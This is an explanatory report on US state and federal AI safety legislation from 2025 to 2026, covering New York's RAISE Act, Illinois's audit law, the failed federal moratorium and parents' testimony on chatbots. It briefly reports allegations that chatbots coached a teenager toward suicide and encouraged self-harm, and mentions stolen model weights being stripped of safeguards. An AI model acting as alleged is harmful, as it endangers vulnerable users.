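In December Hochul proposed striking out the whole bill and replacing it with the text of SB 53, almost word for word. Legislators refused at first, then won back a few provisions, and she signed the act on December 19. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the bargaining, which changed the bill as follows:

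| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers with over $100 million in training computing costs | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the proposal |
| **Unsafe models** | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
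| **Theft of a model** | Always reportable | Reportable after harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Legislators also won a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and must report on AI safety every year. Fees on developers pay for it. California's law created no comparable office. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

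The change to the theft rule was probably the worst loss after the removal of the ban on release. Somebody who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can remove its safeguards and use it without the developer's knowledge. A report is most useful before the thief has hurt anyone. Gounardes had seen this gap in SB 53 and written his bill to close it. He told San Francisco Public Press that he could not get Hochul's office to see his point of view.

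Hochul explained in her signing memorandum that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Others suspected political pressure. One person who had seen her edits told Lapowsky that a new industry campaign fund had "scared her", and The American Prospect reported that the interests favouring her version of the bill had recently held fundraisers for her. Her spokeswoman denied that donations affected her decisions.

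Donations alone don't settle the question, because the bill's author had also raised a large sum for Hochul. Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked. California's text gave her a quick answer to the complaint that every state was inventing its own rules, and President Trump was then preparing an order against state AI laws. Pressure and convenience both favored the same choice, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

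A source quoted by Lapowsky saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing it, because the companies already had to obey the same rules in California. That understates the effect of even Hochul's first proposal, which would have let New York's attorney general enforce the rules too. A second enforcer could matter, since California has yet to bring a public case under SB 53. But the bill's authors had wanted New York to go beyond California, and it mostly did not. Bores said the result at least proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

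### The campaign against Alex Bores

In October 2025 Bores announced that he would run for Congress in the Manhattan district that Jerrold Nadler was leaving. Leading the Future, a super PAC, soon made him its main target. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million, and its funders included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

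The super PAC's first attack ad appeared in December 2025, six months before the Democratic primary and while Hochul was still considering the RAISE Act. It claimed that the act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Later ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, although Lonsdale was helping to pay for them. Bores said he had quit over the company's work on immigration enforcement. The focus on Palantir suggests that the super PAC didn't expect a defence of AI companies to win many votes in one of the most Democratic districts in the country.

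Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against Alex Bores. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that super PACs favouring AI safety rules spent more than $19 million. Over $13 million of that came from a group in the Public First network, which Anthropic partly funds. The crypto executive Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, financed another $3.3 million, and a group backed by AI workers and others spent $2.5 million. Employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign.

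Bores's opponents used the help as a new argument against him. Leading the Future said that Anthropic had bought him, and Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Brad Carson, who runs Public First, replied that his organization had raised $30 million from nonprofit groups before Anthropic gave it $20 million. In Newsday (2026), Carson called the contest a fight between two philosophical movements, both with wealthy supporters.

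Micah Lasher won the primary on June 23, 2026, with about 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly. In his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

The result does not show that the attack worked, because Lasher was the favourite from the start. Nadler and Hochul had endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million into supporting him. A lawyer for Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous. On the betting market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10 per cent in November, when Leading the Future entered the race, to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. But Lasher's chance rose too, from 61 to 68 per cent, so part of the change reflects other candidates falling behind. Bores also lost despite the $19 million spent to support him.

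The funders may have cared less about winning this seat than about the example it would set. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047, said such spending is partly a signal to other politicians (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The model was Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Politicians elsewhere noticed when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024 after Fairshake spent more than $40 million against him.

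The lesson legislators should draw from the Bores race depends partly on the seat. A member who wants to move up faces an open contest in which several million dollars of advertising might matter. An incumbent in a safe seat has much less to fear, and most AI-related super PACs support incumbents anyway. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia criticised AI money after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill, and he still won his state Senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Scott Wiener also won his race for Congress that year.

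Those winners include only people who were willing to run on the subject. Any legislators the campaign deterred would not have introduced a bill, so nobody could count them. Legislators also can't rely on voters to reward the effort. In research by David Shor's firm Blue Rose, AI rose in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Carson was comfortable with either Lasher or Bores and said before the vote, "We win either way". For an advocate, the most useful point may be that the campaign had not persuaded Lasher, Bores's main rival, to abandon the policy.

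### Illinois acts in May

Another frontier AI bill in the Illinois Senate, SB 3312, never left committee. SB 315, which passed, began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Illinois legislators often replace the text of an existing bill in this way to save time.

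Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, announced the new version on May 13, 2026, as part of a package of eight AI bills. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 later that month. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

The bill moved this fast because its wording had already been debated in California and New York and because the two best-known developers supported it. Edly-Allen said Illinois would not wait for Congress, and compared AI to social media, which she said legislators had left alone for too long. California legislators had expressed the same regret in 2024.

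Opponents of SB 1047 had said there was little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Supporters of the Illinois bill could cite the developers themselves. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, told senators that three leading companies had reported a danger in their own safety evaluations. According to NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the companies had found that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Supporters also cited Mythos, a model that Anthropic said was too dangerous to release to the public.

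This kind of testimony partly makes up for the lack of victims. A company has reason to play down the danger of its product, so its admission is more persuasive than the same claim from a campaigner. The admission also makes it hard for the company's lobbyist to dismiss the risk as science fiction before a committee.

The evidence has limits, though. A finding that a model could help with a weapon is a judgment from tests, and no one had carried out such an attack. The companies choose the tests and decide what counts as meaningful help. They may also benefit from calling a model dangerous, because that makes it sound powerful. The findings may still be true, but legislators had no independent way to check them. A company whose report is quoted in favour of regulation might also publish less next time, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

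The bill's House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, preferred to cite events that had already happened. At the signing he mentioned an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water utility. These cases show that people can use AI to do harm, but both appear to have been much smaller than the catastrophes the bill defines, so they support AI regulation in general better than they support this law.

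### The audit requirement

SB 315 requires any developer with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo an independent audit every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and state officials can request the full report. Mondaq calls the audits the most demanding part of the three states' rules. Illinois also protects contractors who report dangers, a group that California had removed from SB 53.

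Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which had also campaigned in New York, told legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. Start-ups like that fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. He argued more convincingly that the threshold will cover more companies over time, because it is a fixed sum in a fast-growing industry. Mondaq reports a forecast that the number of models above the computing threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators can raise a threshold, but they may not find the time.

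Others objected to the bill's audit requirement. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. At a House hearing, another opponent said the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist". The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards.

Senators responded in the week of the vote with amendments that drew on requests from the state's emergency agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments specified who could conduct an audit and what it should include, protected trade secrets, stated that the act created no civil liability, and postponed the deadline by a year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier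 AI Safety Law* (2026).

The extra year was a sensible response to the shortage of auditors, since firms are unlikely to train people for work that no law requires. California's 2026 laws on auditors may help supply them. After the amendments, TechNet still objected to the lack of standards, with some justification. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but are still immature for AI safety.

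A more basic weakness is that the auditor checks only whether a company keeps its own promises. Wisor, who supported the bill, described a company that promises to do four things and does all four. The auditor would confirm this, he said in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". Audits make it harder for a company to break its promises unnoticed but do little about weak ones. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes the result as "real, if modest, accountability" and urges other states to set standards for the frameworks themselves.

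### Why developers came to support the bills

By 2026 large developers already had to follow SB 53 to offer their models in California. A similar law in Illinois added little work, while a very different one could have required separate reports and deadlines, and perhaps changes to the models. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI warned Illinois senators about "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel".

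OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which a few large states adopt the same rules, companies apply them everywhere, and Congress eventually has a model to copy. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois had about 20 per cent of the country's population but about 40 per cent of its AI market. OpenAI says it wants these rules to include published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. On the day the Illinois House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws.

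The revenue threshold also helped, because it left most small companies with no direct cost to complain about and let OpenAI argue that the bill would leave small companies free to innovate. This is the tactic Charles Cameron recommended, in which drafters reduce opposition by changing who bears the costs. Large companies lost little from the threshold, since it mainly spared much smaller firms.

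A critic can reasonably say that these companies endorse only what they already do. Anthropic itself had said that SB 53 would formalise existing practice. That spring, OpenAI had also backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed and which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Fortune (2026) that developers would get "near total protection from liability" in return for a very weak requirement. OpenAI's support for both Illinois bills suggests that it wanted predictable obligations at least as much as strict ones.

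The audits are the best reply, because both companies supported a bill that required them even though neither California nor New York did. California's legislature had removed them from SB 53 at a late stage. But the reply is only partly convincing, because the companies had until 2028 to prepare and would be audited against frameworks they wrote themselves, which made the extra burden real but not very threatening.

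A common standard can also discourage states from passing stronger laws. Kudon objected to Illinois going beyond the other states at all, complaining that its audits violated "the principle that we set out at the very beginning", by which he meant three states following the same framework. If states accept that principle, the first compromise to pass sets the rules for everyone, and it becomes harder for any state to fix a fault such as the narrow definition of an incident. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania raised the same worry in a statement to Capitol News Illinois, asking whether the laws would lead to stronger ones or whether their modest standards would "get locked in as the long-term norm".

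So far, states have adapted the California model. New York shortened the reporting deadline and created an office, and Illinois added audits. Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont had stopped a broad AI bill in 2024, later passed a much narrower law. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, it focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblower protection.

### Accepting the risk but opposing the bill

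In June 2025, the law professor Peter Salib wrote that he was puzzled by writers who accept that AI could kill thousands of people and agree that the danger calls for targeted laws, but oppose each actual bill. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) names three of these writers, all of whom he admires. Kevin Frazier had criticised the RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had criticised SB 1047.

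Frazier had argued that the RAISE Act's fines could be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general had too few staff, that words such as "unreasonable" were vague, and that there might not be enough auditors. Salib replied that these criticisms apply to almost any law, since every statute has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He did not say the criticisms were wrong, but he argued that an objection counts against a bill only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to expect that a legislature will pass it.

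Salib thought the RAISE Act did well by the critics' standards. The $100 million threshold exempted small companies, developers could choose their own safeguards, and private parties could not sue. The critics preferred a uniform federal law, but Salib saw no prospect of one under an administration hostile to AI safety rules. He also did not think a first state law could create a patchwork, since other states could copy it, and Congress could step in later if they wrote conflicting rules.

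He was largely right on that last point, since Illinois and Hochul did copy an existing law, though it was California's. But his warning that rejecting such bills would probably lead to worse law or none looks weaker after SB 53. Ball praised SB 53, so at least one of the critics was willing to support an actual bill once its duties were lighter. Whether SB 53 is better than SB 1047 would have been depends on how much one values the duties it left out.

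Ball and Rozenshtein also worried that one state's view of the right balance between risk and innovation might not represent the country's. The spread of the California model makes this concern more serious, because companies may follow the three states' rules everywhere, and people in other states did not elect the legislators who wrote them. Salib answered that residents of those other states would otherwise have no protection, and that Congress could still replace the state rules with its own. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law.

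## The federal attempts to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

In the summer of 2025 Congress came close to barring many states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. At the time, SB 53 was still in the California legislature, and New York's governor had not yet acted on the RAISE Act. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. The most influential opponents seem to have been worried about present harms to children and performers and about the powers of the states, so their opposition also protected laws about future AI risks. President Trump later tried to restrain the states by executive order, with little effect so far on the frontier AI laws already in force.

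### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's "big, beautiful bill" of tax and spending cuts. Members voted on the whole bill, so the result does not show how many wanted the moratorium. The moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures, according to *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (Tene, 2025).

Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under this procedure, the Byrd rule bars provisions with no more than an incidental effect on the budget. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that an outright ban on state laws was unlikely to survive that test. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal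 broadband money. His committee published its text on June 5 and, on June 25, a revised version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause".

### What a state stood to lose

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021, provides $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had already committed that money to the states, but they had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. Cruz's clause added $500 million and worked like this:

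1. A state could apply for a share of the new $500 million.
2. To receive it, the state had to certify that it would not enforce its AI laws for ten years.
3. If the state enforced one anyway, NTIA could cancel its grant.
4. NTIA could then give the cancelled money to states that had agreed to the pause.

Senators disagreed about how much money step 3 covered. Cruz said the pause was voluntary and applied only to states that chose to take the new money, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that it covered the entire programme. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, used Utah as her example. Utah had a $317 million grant and a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative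 AI. LawAI's *The AI moratorium*, a legal analysis of the updated text, came out between the two senators:

| Whose reading | If Utah refused the new money | If Utah took it and then enforced its AI law |
|---|---|---|
| **Cruz** | Utah kept its $317 million, with no pause | The conditions applied only to the new money |
| **LawAI** | Utah kept its $317 million, with no pause | Utah could lose the new money and the $317 million |
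| **Cantwell** | Utah could not pass the $317 million on to internet companies until it agreed to the pause | Utah could lose the new money and the $317 million |

If NTIA had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah's share would have been about $3.7 million. Under LawAI's reading, Utah would have risked about 85 times that amount to get it. LawAI expected rich states that wanted to regulate AI, such as New York and California, to refuse the money, and thought poorer rural states might accept it. If New York and California had refused, the moratorium might not have affected SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Under Cantwell's reading, it threatened both, and no state could be sure which reading NTIA would adopt.

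### Which opponents moved senators

The moratorium had powerful supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and two of Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also backed it. The opponents included:

- most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary;
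- 40 state attorneys general;
- child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media, and parents whose children had died after online harms;
- performers, whose cause had a champion in Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where the country music industry had backed a 2024 law against copying a singer's voice with AI;
- AI safety advocates, including Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Fewer senators opposed the clause than the final vote suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so even if every Democrat voted to remove it, four Republicans had to join them. Axios (2025) reported that three Republicans, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, had signed a letter on June 25 asking their leader to drop it. But on June 29, Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz. The deal cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses,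 provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The clause then looked likely to survive.

On Monday evening Blackburn abandoned the deal. She, Cantwell and Democrat Ed Markey proposed an amendment to remove the whole clause. Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) lists a second Republican sponsor, Susan Collins of Maine. Counting Hawley and Paul, four Republicans now opposed the clause. The Senate voted a little after four the next morning. By then the clause was lost, so its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, voted to keep it.

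The best evidence therefore concerns why Blackburn changed her mind. On the Senate floor, she said the states were "protecting children in the virtual space" and protecting entertainers (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Cruz had offered exemptions for the same two groups, so he evidently thought her vote depended on them. She said she changed her mind because of "problems with the language", and Cruz complained that "outside interests opposed that deal".

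The governors probably mattered because they gave Republicans a conservative reason, states' rights, to oppose a measure that Trump's advisers wanted. Sanders publicly praised Blackburn for leading the fight. But the governors had objected before Blackburn made her deal, so their letter alone does not explain why she left it.

The senators hardly mentioned catastrophic risk in their public statements. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios that the text would let the administration rescind broadband grants and restore them only if states agreed to the pause. A senator from a rural state could accept this argument about money without believing that AI might kill anyone. Safety groups may have had more influence in private meetings, which leave little public record.

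The alliance was also fragile. Cruz's deal would have spared the laws Blackburn cared about but not frontier AI laws. If he had worded the exemptions more generously, she might well have kept to the deal, and a five-year pause might have become law.

### The executive order of December 2025

Late in 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea after members of both parties opposed it. On December 11, Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband (BEAD) money.

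The order exempted state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and government purchasing, as Kratsios told a House hearing covered in Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. The child-safety exemption made it harder to rebuild the 2025 alliance, because child-safety advocates, who were among its most persuasive members, now had less to lose from a federal override.

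An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this objection to each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The funding threat is also legally weak, because courts expect Congress to state clearly any conditions it attaches to grants, and the 2021 broadband law did not tell states to give up their AI laws.

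In a framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress enact a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws. Congress had not done so by late November.

### Broadband money, lawsuits and a letter to Utah

The money at stake is the "non-deployment" part of BEAD, which states can spend on things such as digital training and telehealth once they have paid for their networks. About $21 billion of the programme's money remains, partly because the administration made states choose cheaper networks. Michigan is waiting for more than half a billion dollars, according to KMUW's *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects* (2026).

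NTIA was supposed to publish rules for this money in March 2026. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that it still had not done so at the end of September, and that senators from both parties wrote to complain. One of them, Jeanne Shaheen, said New Hampshire had nearly $200 million waiting. The delay affected every state, whatever its AI laws, and no state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law so far. California and Illinois, which both have frontier laws, were the last two states to get their network plans approved, but NTIA blamed mapping errors in one and high costs in the other.

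California faced similar pressure over its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic. In November it accepted $1.4 billion of federal broadband (BEAD) money, although consumer advocates feared that the conditions would effectively nullify the law. The state said it still wanted to enforce the law, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

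The Justice Department's first lawsuit against a state AI law since the order challenged a law on discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 law, which required developers to guard against AI systems that treat groups unfairly in areas such as hiring and housing. The department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law forced companies to discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed a much weaker replacement on May 14, before the court ruled. The lawsuit may have hastened this, but Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original.

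In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed the law named in the proposal. In August the Justice Department supported xAI in another lawsuit, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. By late November no court had endorsed the administration's case for overriding state AI laws.

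The administration's clearest success against a frontier bill came in Utah, after a single letter. HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, resembled SB 53 and used the same computing threshold. It would also have required large developers to publish child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the letter helped to stop it. That is plausible, since Utah's Republican legislators had more reason than California's Democrats to avoid a fight with a Republican White House. Fiefia plans to try again in 2027.

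### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption first point to the cost of following many laws at once. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that state laws can conflict. For example, some states require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. He added that small firms suffer most and might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Supporters also fear that delay and legal costs will help Chinese competitors.

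CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence of the size of the benefit.

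The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. In its suit against Colorado, xAI argued that the state was regulating conduct elsewhere, because its law applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it. The argument has force for frontier models, because developers may follow a few large states' rules everywhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Frontier laws would probably survive a similar challenge, which is one reason supporters of preemption want Congress to act.

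Critics reply that the patchwork of state laws is smaller than it sounds. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33, in 12 states, placed specific duties on companies that develop or use AI. Many of the others funded research or dealt with government's own use of AI. Hayden accepts that a narrow federal law could usefully override some state rules. Two large states can create a conflict by themselves, so a low count does not rule out a patchwork problem. But it does show that the usual figure of more than 1,000 bills is misleading, because most bills fail.

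The three frontier laws differ but don't conflict. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's usual 15-day one. Schruers's better example comes from online safety laws, which the exemptions for children would partly protect.

Critics objected most strongly that the moratorium put nothing in place of the state laws. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047, said Congress should not stop states from protecting people "while here in Congress, we do nothing". In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.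 On that view, the case for a national rule is strongest for frontier laws, which the child-safety groups had helped to save. The FRONTIER Act, now before the House, would create federal duties and preempt some state ones.

### How AI laws divide the parties

The moratorium divided Republicans among themselves more than it divided Republicans from Democrats. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied why some earlier AI bills won support from both parties and others did not. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also examined the testimony and votes on AI laws that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

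In the survey, 65 per cent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Only 45 per cent favoured making companies assess the risks of certain products, and support was again similar in both parties. The parties disagreed about how forceful government should be. Among Democrats, 67 per cent favoured formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, who gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

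The laws showed a similar pattern:

| Law | What the debate was about | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Idaho, 2019** | Public access to the workings of tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| **Illinois, 2019** | Telling job applicants that AI would review their video interviews | Both parties |
| **Illinois, 2021** | Making employers report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
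| **Colorado, 2021** | Racial discrimination in insurance pricing | Party-line vote |
| **Colorado, 2022** | Facial recognition in schools and policing | Both parties |

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. After opponents disputed whether there was any racial bias to fix, its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued only for transparency. The bail industry, which stood to lose business if courts used the tools to release more defendants, helped him. In Colorado, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, but none had testified on insurance.

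Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a bill can avoid a partisan fight if its backers present AI as a new problem, choose light requirements, bring witnesses both parties trust and stay away from subjects the parties already fight over. They call the last tactic "subsystem shopping". They also warn that agreement on light requirements may be a "pseudo-consensus", because Democrats may see such a law as a first step toward further regulation, while Republicans may see it as a way to prevent further regulation.

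Some of the evidence is weak. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators replied, the researchers looked only at bills that passed, and all the evidence predates most of the public debate about frontier models. Still, the findings fit much of what followed. The administration chose a discrimination law for its first lawsuit and called it "woke", while SB 53, a transparency bill, had passed the California Senate unanimously in its earlier form. Illinois and Utah fit less well. The Illinois House approved compulsory audits unanimously, and in Utah a Republican's transparency bill had support in committee until the White House objected.

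## AI bills with a visible affected group: bereaved families and data-centre neighbours

Opponents of SB 1047 could say that no advanced AI model had caused the harm the bill was meant to prevent. From 2025, legislators also heard from two groups who said AI was already hurting them: parents whose children had died or injured themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and people who lived near data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

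Bereaved families and data-centre neighbours won large majorities and some quick concessions from companies. But their bills did not become law noticeably faster than the frontier bills, and a strict California bill on children's chatbots was vetoed, as SB 1047 had been.

### The parents' testimony

On September 16, 2025, a Senate subcommittee held what *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) calls the first major congressional hearing on chatbot safety (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Three parents testified, along with a psychologist and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

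Matthew Raine's son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. Raine (2025) told the senators in *Written Testimony* that ChatGPT had "spent months coaching him towards suicide". Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer had died in 2024, aged 14, after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. The third parent testified as Jane Doe. Her son had begun to injure himself after using the same service but survived, according to CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk*.

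The companies declined to attend. FOX 13's *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence* reports that just before the hearing, OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers, including ways to detect underage users and let parents block access during set hours. The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI all told NPR they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer. In October, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The companies were also facing lawsuits and bad publicity, so the hearing alone doesn't explain these changes.

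A senator can dispute an expert's estimate of a future risk much more easily than a father's account of his son's last months, and few politicians would want to be filmed disputing the father. Garcia and the Raines also kept coming back, much as Jeanne White had visited senators about AIDS care in 1990.

### What the courts have decided

The parents' accounts of what caused the deaths remain allegations, and no court is known to have found that a chatbot caused a death. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and says that he had thought about suicide before he used the chatbot and that it repeatedly told him to seek help. Garcia sued Character.AI's owner and Google in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed, but at that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. The companies agreed in January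 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury weighed the evidence.

Chat logs record what a chatbot told a child, and some published exchanges are shocking, but they don't reveal what the child would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide even if the chatbot makes no difference, and it may have helped others. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar young people who did and did not use chatbots.

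Legislators acted without waiting for that research, although the evidence about causation was uncertain. Supporters of frontier bills had also asked them to act on uncertain evidence, but here children had died, and it was easy to understand how a chatbot might have contributed.

### California signs one chatbot bill and vetoes another

Governor Newsom acted on two bills about children and chatbots on October 13, 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53. He signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, which Garcia had supported. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right that SB 53 does not give anyone.

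Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child if they could foresee that it might encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversations. Newsom wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might ban minors from using the chatbots entirely. Technology trade groups had made the same complaint.

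He had a reasonable point. Nobody can yet guarantee what a chatbot will say over thousands of conversations, so a company's lawyers might have advised it to exclude children altogether. Supporters of the bill could reply that companies should keep a product away from children until they can control it.

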